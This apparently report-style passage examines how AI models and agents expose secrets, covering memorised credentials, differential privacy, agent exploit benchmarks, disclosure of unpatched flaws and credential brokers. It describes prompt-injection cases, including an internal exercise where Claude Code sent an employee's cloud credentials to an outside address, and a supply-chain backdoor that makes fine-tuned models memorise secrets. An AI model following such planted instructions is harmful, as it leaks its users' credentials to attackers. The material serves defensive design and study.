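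Scanners miss credentials that lack a recognisable format, as they did with the passwords in saved approvals. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) uses separate categories for "generic secrets" and for credentials that fit no other group. But all six keys in the 2026 study had a regular format and length set by their providers, so a scan with up-to-date patterns should have found them. Either the developers didn't run such a scan, or it missed some copies. None of these studies trained the same model with and without a scan, so the size of the benefit from scanning is unknown.

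Removing duplicates from training data reduces the repetition that makes memorisation likely. It takes some computing time and usually removes little useful text. The CodeParrot study found a correlation that supports this step, but didn't test it by experiment. Ordinary tools look for duplicate files or passages, so they may miss one key pasted into 20 otherwise different files. A developer could search for repeated random strings instead. Catal and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates from their data, and their models still memorised some of it, so removing duplicates reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it.

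### Training with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single training sample can affect the finished model. The training software computes the change to the weights that each sample calls for, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the average. If *D* and *D*′ are two sets of training data that differ in one sample, and *M* is the training procedure, then for any set *S* of possible models

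P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

where *δ* is a small allowance for failure. A low *ε* means that the model would have turned out much the same without the sample.

Catal and colleagues fine-tuned six code models on 1,346 Python files, with and without differential privacy. They gave each model the first half of each of 3,000 training snippets and checked whether it reproduced the second half exactly or almost exactly. Even the weakest privacy setting, *ε* = 10, reduced memorisation of licence texts by about 70% and of import statements (lines that load other code) by almost 100%, but it reduced memorisation of control flow, such as loops and conditions, by only about 20%.

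The models did about as well as before on programming problems, and training took about as long. However, the statistical test compared only six models, so it could easily miss a modest loss of coding ability. With six models, the lowest *p*-value the test can produce is 0.031, which is what Catal and colleagues report for the drop in memorisation.

The formal guarantee at *ε* = 10 is also too weak to be much use. It allows an outcome to be *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely with the sample as without it. At *ε* = 0.1, the factor is only 1.1. The measured reduction at *ε* = 10 is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of extraction attempt, and the guarantee doesn't rule out that a better attempt would succeed. The guarantee covers only one sample at a time. For a key that appears in *k* samples, *ε* rises to *kε*, so developers still need to remove duplicates.

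Catal and colleagues studied code snippets rather than credentials, and fine-tuning rather than the much larger initial training. A random key that appears once should be among the easiest things to hide with noise, but someone should test that before a company relies on it.

### Filtering outputs and unlearning

A filter checks what the model writes and deletes anything that looks like a credential. A developer can easily add one to a finished model, and it would make Zhao and colleagues' method harder, because their local model learns from answers that contain well-formed keys. The six keys got past whatever filters the three deployed models had. A filter misses the same kinds of credentials as a scanner, and it can also miss a key that the model writes in an altered form, as the winning defences in the SaTML contest did. It also interferes with legitimate work, such as reformatting a user's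 own configuration file. Anyone running a model with public weights can leave the filter out.

*Unlearning* means adjusting the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces particular text. It is appealing because retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. But the developer needs to know which secrets to remove, and a list of them is itself worth stealing. The adjustment may also damage related abilities, and it doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

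It is hard to confirm that unlearning has worked because memorisation is defined broadly, and a model that no longer gives the key in response to the tested prompts may still give it in response to another. Nie and colleagues leave unlearning out of their list of remedies, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test it. On this evidence, unlearning is better treated as a last resort for secrets that nobody can revoke.

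### Why revocation settles the matter for credentials

Revoking a secret removes the reason to extract it, whereas the remedies so far are meant to lower the chance that the model reveals it. Once the mapping service rejects the access token, it no longer matters whether the model can recite the token or whether copies remain in old repositories, logs and other companies' models. In the earlier condition for a worthwhile attack, *pV* > *c*, revocation reduces *V* to about zero, whatever the value of *p*.

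The owner of a leaked credential can revoke it without the model's developer, who may be unknown or unwilling to help. The owner then has to create a new credential and update every program that used the old one, and any program they miss may stop working. Revocation also has to wait until someone notices the leak, which can take a long time.

An expiry date disables a leaked credential automatically. Models usually reach the public months after their developers collect the training data, so an access token that lasts an hour would stop working long before anyone could extract it from a new model. A token without an expiry date might still work years later.

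Other secrets have no issuer who can cancel them. If a model has memorised a customer's medical history or a company's private code, that information remains useful to anyone who extracts it. The same is true of a description of an unfixed flaw. A company can stop using an encryption key, but anyone who has the key and copies of files encrypted with it can still read those files.

A developer with limited time should first separate credentials from other secrets. The priority for credentials is to have their owners revoke them, and cleaning the training data prevents the next model from learning new ones. Keeping information out of training matters far more for the other secrets, because no later step reliably undoes the exposure.

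### Private code and user sessions

A company can fine-tune a model on its own code or documents to teach it the company's conventions. Suppose the company with the ticket assistant fine-tunes a model on two years of tickets and engineers' notes. Customers have pasted passwords into some tickets, and the notes include database logins. These credentials were never public, so services that search the internet for leaks won't find them, and their owners have no reason to revoke them.

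Zhao and colleagues' controlled test is closer to this situation than to the training of a commercial model. They fine-tuned on a small set containing keys that had never been public, and someone who saw only the output recovered between a third and a half of them. Keys would make up a much smaller proportion of a company's data, so the recovery rate should be lower, but a few leaked database logins are enough to do damage.

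Unlike the developer of a public model, the company owns the data, so it can scan the tickets, replace any credentials it finds, and rotate those that still work. Differential privacy is also more practical here, since Catal and colleagues tested it at this stage of training. Only people who could have read the training data should be allowed to query the model, because the model may repeat any of that data. If that rule is too restrictive, the company can leave the documents out of training and let the assistant look them up when needed. The document store can then check who is asking, and deleting a document from the store removes the assistant's access to it.

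Training a model on a company's own machines doesn't fully protect the training data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes tampered model code, the software that comes with a downloaded model and runs during training. This code can make the model memorise secrets from the private data. Blocking network access during training wouldn't prevent the theft, because the attacker recovers the secrets later with ordinary queries to the finished model. A company should use model code only from a source it trusts and review it like any other program that handles private data.

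Secrets can also enter training data through user sessions, a less visible route. When an engineer pastes a configuration file into an outside assistant, the provider may keep the session and, if its terms allow, train a later model on it. Yang and colleagues cite reports that Samsung employees had disclosed company secrets to ChatGPT this way, which raised the concern that OpenAI might train on them. Coding tools can also collect files that users never pasted. Zhao and colleagues mention a user's complaint that a tool called ZCode had uploaded whole project folders without clear consent, including change histories, which can still contain deleted credentials. The complaint is unconfirmed, and even if the files were uploaded, they may not have been used for training.

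A company can choose a provider whose contract rules out training on its sessions, but it can't easily verify that the provider complies. It is safer to treat any credential that enters an outside session as exposed and rotate it, as NordLayer's assistant advised after listing the engineer's environment variables. The company can't rotate an unfixed flaw, so it should check the provider's terms before an engineer pastes in a vulnerability report to get help with a repair.

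## Handling vulnerability details

Because nobody can revoke a leaked description of an unfixed flaw, a company should estimate how much a leak would help an attacker before it lets an AI system read one. If *W* is the value to the attacker of a working attack, the leaked detail is worth about

*V* = *W* × [P(attack works with the detail) − P(attack works without it)]

A vulnerability report makes little difference to an attacker who would have found the flaw anyway, or who couldn't build an attack even with the report. To estimate how much extra information helps, researchers have had AI agents work on the same flaws with and without it, in isolated copies of real software.

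### What a description adds

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, including website plug-ins and Python packages. An agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) within five attempts when it could read their public descriptions, but only one (7%) when it couldn't. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

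Each run cost $3.52 on average, and the agent took about as many steps without the vulnerability description as with it. Five runs on each of the 15 flaws would therefore have cost about $264 either way. The agent produced 13 working attacks with the descriptions, at about $20 each, and only one without them. Prices have changed since 2024, but the ratio shows why an attacker would want the descriptions.

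Without the vulnerability description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. The descriptions apparently helped with more than finding the flaw, although five cases are too few to be sure.

Later studies found smaller gains. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested three agent designs, all using GPT-4o, on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The best success rates were 13% without a description of the flaw and 25% with one. Over five attempts, one design, AutoGPT, did better without the description because it was free to look for easier flaws. In another case, it was given a description of a flaw in a payroll program but got in through an easier flaw in the login form. A leaked report about a difficult flaw adds little to the risk if the system also has an easy flaw that anyone can find.

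*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, and its task is easier. The agent only has to trigger the flaw, usually by crashing the program, without gaining anything from it. GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of cases when given only the source code, and in 9.4% when also given a description of the flaw. Half of these descriptions had 24 words or fewer. Even a report of a sentence or two can therefore help an attacker, so an agent that gets only the titles of bug reports still holds information worth protecting.

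### What a patch gives away

A patch changes the faulty code, so anyone who compares the software before and after can see roughly where the flaw was. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps language models demonstrate 100 web application flaws. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, given only the descriptions, each produced a working demonstration for 8% of the flaws. Adding the patch raised the rates to 13% and 20%, respectively, and adding the full source of the changed files raised them to 21% and 34%.

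Most users receive updates as *binaries*, programs compiled into machine instructions, which are much harder to read than source code. In *CYBERBINGYM*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use a patched binary to find the flaw it fixed. For each of 100 known flaws, the agent received the old and patched binaries, without source code or a description of the flaw. It succeeded if it produced an input that made the old version fail but not the patched one.

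OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 recovered 88% of the flaws, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 recovered 85%, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 recovered 64%. Turning a flaw into a working attack was much harder; Codex succeeded in 20% of the tasks, Claude Code in 6%, and Kimi Code in none.

The researchers also ran Codex and Kimi Code on 50 of the tasks with a description of the flaw. The table lists the results alongside those of the earlier studies.

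| Study and agent | Patch available | Success without a description | Success with a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | No | 7% | 87% |
| Zhu and colleagues, best result | No | 13% | 25% |
| *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 | No | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex | Yes | 90% | 86% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, Kimi Code | Yes | 64% | 70% |

The first two rows count working attacks and the others count triggered flaws, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In the last two rows, the description changed the outcome by two tasks for Codex and three for Kimi Code, which could easily be chance. An agent that has the patch can already learn most of what a description would say.

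The patch made a clearer difference. On 20 tasks, Codex recovered 55% of the flaws when it had only the old binary and 90% when it also had the patch. It produced working attacks on 25% of the tasks with the patch, up from 10% without it, although that is a change from two tasks to five. The researchers read all 26 successful attacks from the main experiment and found that information from the patch had led directly to the exploited flaw in 17.

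This supports the view that secrecy matters most before a patch is out. The evidence is indirect, though, because Wijayadi and colleagues never gave an agent the description without the patch. The claim that descriptions are valuable before a patch is based on older models. Codex recovered 11 of the 20 flaws with neither a patch nor a description, so newer agents may need leaked reports less than GPT-4 did. However, automated testing had already found all of these flaws, and subtler ones may be harder to rediscover.

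Descriptions of a flaw can also remain useful after it is patched. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their agent received the source code of each patch and its *commit message*, the programmer's note explaining the change. It could test its ideas on an unpatched kernel but had no internet access. It reproduced 56 of the flaws with GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 47 with GPT-5.1 Codex. Without the commit messages, the totals fell to 39 and 36 respectively.

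The drop was largest where the message had given steps for triggering the flaw, and removing messages that disclosed nothing made almost no difference. Without the message, the agent using the stronger model failed to reproduce 23 flaws that it had reproduced with the message, and reproduced six that it had missed with the message. That split is too uneven to attribute to chance.

Several differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Codex could try each input on both the old and the patched program to check whether it had found the right flaw, while the kernel agent could run only the unpatched version. GPT-5.6 is also a newer model, and kernel flaws may be harder to work out from the changed code alone. A written description may therefore help mainly when an agent can't quite work out the flaw from the patch.

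In either case, attackers can start work as soon as a patch appears. A run with GPT-5.1 Codex Max took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. Pu and colleagues cite research showing that kernel fixes often take dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to reach the versions people use. Reproducing a crash is well short of a working attack, but this delay gives attackers plenty of time to develop one. Once a patch is public, getting it installed quickly therefore protects users more than keeping the report secret.

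### Does the model already know the flaw?

These experiments used publicly known flaws, so a model's training data could have included descriptions of some of them. If so, the results would overstate what an agent can do with a report of a new flaw, and withholding a report from a session would protect less than it seems to.

Pu and colleagues checked this by comparing flaws from before and after their models' *knowledge cutoff*, the date the training data ends. The cutoff was 30 September 2024 for both models. Fifty-eight of the patches were older than that and 42 were newer.

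| Model | Success before the cutoff | Success after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% | 45.2% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but with so few flaws the test can't rule out a fairly large effect. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the difference is 6 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −14 to +26 points. Memorisation might account for none of the success on older flaws or a sizeable part of it.

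The success rate after the cutoff is more informative than the comparison. The agent reproduced 22 of 42 flaws that were patched after its training data ended, so it must have relied on the patch, the message and its own testing. *CyberGym* made a similar comparison for four models and found no significant difference either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, triggered 11.9% of flaws from before its cutoff and 12.5% of those from after.

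Vulnerability details that someone supplies during a session appear to matter more than details already in the model's weights. A company can control what is supplied, but it has little say over what a model learned in training. A flaw that its engineers found last week isn't in any model's weights unless someone has since trained a model on the report.

### Large stores of unpatched findings

AI tools now find flaws faster than people can fix them, so those who use the tools accumulate reports of unfixed flaws that attackers would want. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. By May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress is now limited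 by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what the model finds.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that these scans had found 23,019 possible flaws by May. Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and judged over 90% to be real. According to the public dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), 1,596 flaws had been disclosed to 281 projects by 22 May.

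By 2 November, the total had reached 37,966 findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only 7,349 of them appeared in Anthropic's public register. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck sorted the register as follows.

| Status in the public register | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
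| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The register therefore lists 5,059 flaws without a recorded fix. Another 30,617 findings are outside it, and nobody knows how many are real. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The register may also undercount fixes if maintainers have repaired flaws that it hasn't yet updated.

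The gap between findings and fixes is widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since September. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in how people judge a rival source, but it used data that Anthropic published.

Anthropic follows *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch before publishing. The usual period is 90 days or until a patch is available, but Anthropic may hold details back for longer. When Help Net Security described a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, the maintainers had already patched it, but the technical details were still private.

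Disclosure also creates new copies of vulnerability details. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for everything. Each of those maintainers now has a smaller store of unpatched findings, perhaps in an ordinary inbox or a bug tracker that an AI assistant can read. Glasswing's partners presumably keep the findings about their own products as well. An attacker could get some of this material by breaking into a volunteer maintainer's account, which may be much easier than breaking into Anthropic.

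There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI tool leaking details of unpatched vulnerabilities. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who steals a report can use it to attack other people's machines, and the victims cannot tell whether the attacker learned of the flaw from a leak or discovered it independently. A stolen password, by contrast, leaves a record when someone logs in with it.

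The reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview would let an intruder use the model to search for flaws. It wouldn't by itself reveal the flaws Anthropic or its partners have already found, because those findings are in registers, reports and other users' sessions. The intruder would also need access to one of these, and there is no public evidence that this happened.

### A procedure for one report

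Suppose the company with the ticket assistant wants a coding agent to fix its login page. The agent needs to read the vulnerability report about that page, but not the company's other reports.

The company should give the agent one report per session and no standing access to the bug tracker. A program outside the model can copy the chosen report into the session, so the agent never has a login for the tracker. Suppose the tracker has 400 open reports, the agent works through them in 400 sessions, and each session has the 0.5% chance of exposure used earlier. If an exposed session reveals everything the agent can reach, the company should expect about two reports to be exposed. If the agent had standing access to the tracker, there would be an 87% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰) that all 400 would be exposed.

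Handling each bug report in a separate session also limits the damage a malicious report can do. Outsiders write many of these reports, and one may contain text planted to make the agent reveal vulnerability details. An agent that can access only that report has no details of other vulnerabilities to reveal.

This rule makes duplicates harder to spot, which matters because 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's register are duplicates. An ordinary search program can compare the reports and return only the report numbers of likely matches. If that doesn't work well enough, the company can run a separate agent that compares reports and can send text only to the staff who manage the tracker.

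The agent should have no web access while an unpatched report is in its context. Even a harmless search can disclose something, because a query that combines a product's name with an error message tells the search company where to look. Web pages can also contain planted text that asks for the report. Developers can download the documentation beforehand and keep a local copy of the packages that the agent may need. (General limits on outgoing traffic matter here too, but they apply to every kind of secret.)

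Agents seem able to do this sort of work without web access. Pu and colleagues' agent had no internet access and still reproduced more than half of the kernel flaws. Wijayadi and colleagues turned off web search and let their agents reach only the models' own services and standard package repositories. Repairing a flaw differs from triggering it, but both require the agent to work out from the code what is wrong.

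When the session ends, the company should delete the transcript, the crash files and any working copies, and keep the report only in the tracker. Deleting the transcript conflicts with David C's advice to log a model's inputs and outputs. One compromise is to keep a permanent record of which account opened which report and when, and to store the full transcript briefly under the same access rules as the tracker.

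Each vulnerability report should have a list naming everyone who can read it in practice, including any outside company that runs the model. The list can grow when an organization reports a flaw in someone else's software, because the maintainer may paste the report into an AI assistant to check it. The sender should therefore say in advance which tools are acceptable.

The patch needs protection until its release because it can reveal as much as the report. Developers can prepare it in a private copy of the project and publish the source code at the same time as the update that users install. If they publish the source first, attackers can study it while users have nothing to install. The commit message can state the severity and the affected versions without giving the steps that trigger the flaw. Pu and colleagues' agent succeeded with 75% of the patches whose messages gave such steps,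 although there were only eight.

A company shouldn't relax these rules as soon as the patch exists. The agents in *CyberGym* found patches that hadn't fully fixed the flaw, so someone should first rerun the triggering input, and some variations of it, on the patched version. Users also install patches slowly. Research cited by Wijayadi and colleagues found that 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, almost two months after its disclosure.

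### What the model can work out for itself

A company can withhold a vulnerability report from an agent, but a capable model may find the same flaw by reading the code. Developers have three main ways to limit this ability, and all three affect defenders as well as attackers.

Developers can train a model to refuse requests for attacks. This needs no extra system, but how often the model refuses depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports early tests in which OpenAI's o3 refused about 40% of requests for a demonstration attack and GPT-5 refused more than 82%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10% after minor changes to the prompt. The researchers caution that these rates don't apply to agents, and cite another study in which Codex refused 11.2% of tasks and other agents refused none.

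Refusals also help only if the attacker uses a model that refuses. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of demonstration attacks, which raised its average score for one kind of flaw from 6.58 to 9.38 out of 26. The best model they tested scored 16.96. The figures are rough, because another model did the scoring and nobody ran the attacks, but they suggest that attackers can improve a freely available model at modest cost.

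A *classifier* is a separate program that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. A developer can update it without retraining the model, and a user who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past it. But an engineer testing a patch and an attacker may ask for the same thing in the same words, in which case a classifier strict enough to block the attacker also blocks the engineer. A classifier also has no effect on a model that an attacker runs on their own computer.

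Vetted-access programmes grant access based on who the user is, rather than assessing each request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offers qualifying teams some of the tools it developed for Mythos Preview. Vetting suits defenders better than refusals do, because approved researchers don't have to justify every request. Wijayadi and colleagues ran their main experiments through such programmes, with the safeguards turned off, so their results show what the models can do. An ordinary customer might get less help from the same models.

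Approval takes time, however, and is likely to favour large companies over the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. It also makes an approved user's login worth stealing, because anyone who has it gets the model without the restrictions. These accounts therefore need narrow permissions, short-lived access tokens and prompt removal when someone changes jobs. Infosecurity Magazine has reported that Anthropic extended Mythos access to 150 more organisations, each with accounts to protect.

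A sensible approach combines the three measures, with refusals and classifiers for the public and fewer restrictions for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. But Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview.

None of these measures protects a report that is already in an agent's context. A model trained to refuse to write attacks may still summarise a bug report, since that is an ordinary office task. A classifier built to detect attack code may not flag a plain sentence about a flaw in the login page. For reports a company already holds, the handling procedure matters more than the model's safeguards.

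### Sharing details or holding them back

Defenders have good reasons to want vulnerability details shared widely. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) used 615 tasks to measure how much these details help with repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 patched 82.3% of the flaws when it received an input that triggered the flaw and a log of the crash. When it started from the code alone, it found and fixed the same flaw in only 7.6% of the tasks. A full report makes a flaw much easier to repair, but the gap is somewhat misleading, because the model working from the code alone found and fixed a flaw of some kind in 19.2% of the tasks, and each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

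Keeping a flaw secret is also less useful if attackers can find it themselves. The agents in *CyberGym* discovered 34 previously unreported flaws, and attackers can run similar agents. If they do, withholding a report mostly hinders people who follow the rules. Users also need some information from the maker to decide which update to install first or whether to switch off a feature.

The argument for holding details back is that showing them to more people doesn't necessarily produce more patches. Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws by November, and the register recorded 217 fixes. Some open-source developers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they can't keep up, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool cURL, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received.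 Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity.

Projects with paid staff to handle the reports cope better. HotHardware reports that Mozilla patched 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox after searching it with Mythos Preview. There is a shortage of people who can check a report and write a safe patch, and publishing the details more widely doesn't fix that.

Each additional reader of a vulnerability report adds risk. Suppose every person or system with a copy has a 2% chance of leaking it before the patch is out. The risk of a leak is 2% with one reader, 18% with ten, and 64% with 50. The first few readers may write the patch, but the fiftieth probably contributes very little to it. A complete report, which includes the input that triggers the vulnerability, also does the most damage if it leaks.

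The disagreement therefore depends largely on timing and on who can act. Before a patch exists, the people who can write one should get the full report, including the triggering input, and others should get only what they need to protect themselves. If attackers are already using the flaw, keeping it secret does little good, and users should hear about it immediately, even without a patch.

Without a disclosure deadline, maintainers could ignore a report for years. A 90-day deadline puts pressure on them, but enforcing it strictly for thousands of reports would make public many flaws that overworked volunteers hadn't had time to fix. It seems better to extend the deadline for maintainers who are making progress, send the most serious reports first, and offer a tested patch with each one. Anthropic's Claude Security tool already proposes patches for the flaws it finds, though someone still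 has to review them.

As soon as the patch is out, the maker should announce the flaw and its severity, because attackers can study the patch and users need a reason to install it. The maker can wait a few weeks to publish the steps that trigger the flaw. Codex gained nothing from a description once it had the patch, but the results for the Linux kernel suggest that a clear explanation still helps some attackers while users are updating. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and knows of attacks on two of them, so publication hasn't yet led to many known attacks.

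## Keeping credentials out of the model's view

Unlike a vulnerability report, a credential can stay out of the model's context without making the model less effective, as long as another component adds it to the request.

### Four ways to give an agent a credential

Suppose the ticket assistant runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks its commands can reach. The company can give it access to the order system in four ways, listed from worst to best.

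| How the company supplies the credential | Who can read it | What a successful prompt injection obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the prompt | The model, the company that runs the model, and anyone who can open the transcripts or logs | The credential, which works from anywhere until someone revokes it |
| In a file or environment variable | Any program the agent runs, and the model once a program prints the value | The credential, after one extra step |
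| Present only during set-up | The set-up script and the programs it starts | Nothing, unless the script left a copy behind |
| Added by a credential broker | The broker and the service that receives the request | Only the requests that the broker will pass on |

Putting a credential in an environment variable instead of the prompt keeps it out of the context when the session starts, but the agent can still run a command that reads it. Storing the credential in a secrets manager, a program that keeps credentials encrypted, doesn't prevent this if the company then copies it into the agent's environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can still read it there.

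Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine instructions from a colleague. One step told Claude Code to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats, though this rate is for one well-written prompt, not for attacks in general. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter that looks for planted text had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent can reach would have stopped the attack.

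Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running customers' agents, once had a similar weakness. Claude's code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then have used the access tokens found there to start new sessions without the original restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the engineers considered limiting what the tokens allowed but didn't want to rely on guesses about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, so they moved the tokens out of the sandbox.

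Some tasks need a credential only at the beginning, for example to download private software packages. In the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, a company can mark such a credential as a secret, which the set-up script can read but Codex removes before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*.

A set-up script can undo this protection by writing the secret to a file. Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and in business accounts everyone with access to the environment shares that copy. A key left in a configuration file could therefore appear in a colleague's session.

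When Anthropic sets up a code repository for an agent, it copies the repository with an access token and configures Git so that the agent can later send and fetch changes without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is kept afterwards. Git normally records a repository's address in a plain text file in the project folder, including any token written into the address, so a company that copies this approach should check that file.

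Set-up secrets also don't suit a program that needs its credential throughout the task. A user in the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets* had a Python program that called several language models, so it needed their keys for as long as it ran. A company with such a program has to choose between an environment variable and a broker.

### One request through a broker

In the design that Kenney and colleagues describe, the agent receives a list of *connectors*. Each connector is a record that holds a service's address, the method of logging in and a reference to the stored credential. The agent sees only the connector's name. If the ticket assistant wants the status of order 5512, the request goes through these steps:

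1. The model names the orders connector and asks for order 5512.
2. The broker, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the request is going to the address in the connector's record. It adds no credential to a request for any other address.
3. The broker takes the credential from its store, or *vault*, adds it to the request and sends the request on.
4. The order system checks the credential and returns the order's status.
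5. The broker removes any credential from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

Many command-line tools read a key from an environment variable and won't start without one. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore put a meaningless placeholder in the variable, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) replaces it with the real key in outgoing requests. In an example from OpenAI, an agent asks GitHub for the user's account details. GitHub receives a working access token, but if the agent prints the variable, it sees only the placeholder.

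OpenAI's version has two lists, one of addresses the sandbox can contact and another of those that can receive the credential. The second list should be much shorter. Anthropic also offers an "unrestricted" setting that removes the second list, so the proxy will give the credential to any address the sandbox can contact. Even with a short list, the services on it receive the credential, so E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, advises customers to choose hosts they trust.

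A web request has headers, which carry information such as a login, and a body, which carries the content. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends replacing the placeholder only in headers, because agents often fill the body with material they are working on. If the proxy also replaces placeholders in the body, planted text could cause an agent to include the placeholder in a comment on an approved website, and the proxy would then publish the real key. The proxy replaces placeholders in both places unless the customer specifies otherwise.

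Brokers differ most in the last step, cleaning the service's reply. Anthropic's proxy changes only outgoing requests, so if a program uses the stored key to obtain a temporary access token, the token arrives in the sandbox, where the agent can read it. Anthropic tells customers to exchange the key for a token themselves and store the token in the vault. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, masks such tokens by default in its agent sandboxes. Developers can turn the masking off, but Docker says this makes credentials less isolated.

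A placeholder also fails if a program has to compute something from the secret. Some services, including Amazon's cloud, require each request to carry a signature computed with the key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. For these services, OpenAI recommends keeping the key in the company's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the whole operation.

### A test of one vault

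On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested the vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran two experiments in which sandboxed code had a single connector, to GitHub in one and to FRED, a database of economic statistics, in the other. They made 16 probes and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand.

They searched for the credential in the environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, and in the request as the program had prepared it. They sent requests to three services that repeat whatever they receive, and to OpenAI's interface, which was unrelated to either connector. They also tried to contact the internal addresses from which cloud servers obtain their own credentials. A sandbox that could reach those addresses would have ambient authority even if the vault leaked nothing.

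All 16 probes gave the expected result. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox or in the three services' replies. OpenAI's interface rejected the requests because they had no login, and the cloud addresses didn't respond within six seconds. GitHub accepted its request even though the program that made it held no credential. This success helps in interpreting the other probes, because a vault with no working credential would also have leaked nothing.

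The FRED connector failed because Corvic's vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so requests returned an error saying the key was missing. The researchers scored functionality and security separately, and this failure is not one of the 16 results. It exposed nothing, but it could lead to a leak if an engineer on a deadline pastes the key into the prompt to get around the problem.

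The test is a useful check that the product's basic mechanism works, but the sample is small and the researchers have an interest in the result. They chose the probes themselves, so 16 out of 16 doesn't show how often the vault would fail in use. They didn't test redirects, browser tools or an approved service that an attacker had taken over, and they didn't verify how the vault encrypts its contents or separates its customers. The test also didn't include any attempt to defeat the vault with prompt injection. Kenney and colleagues think the most valuable next step is to run an established benchmark of these attacks.

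They also rated eight threats before and after adding a vault. They used their own judgement to rate each threat on two scales from 1 to 5, then multiplied the ratings for a score of up to 25.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through planted text | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
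| Connector with more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived access token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores come from a vault vendor, and someone who didn't sell vaults might choose different numbers. The experiments also provide evidence on only some of the rows. The pattern is still plausible. The scores fall furthest for threats that require someone to read the credential. The score for a connector with too much access falls only from 20 to 15, because a broker doesn't reduce a credential's scope.

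### CapSeal and limits on each request

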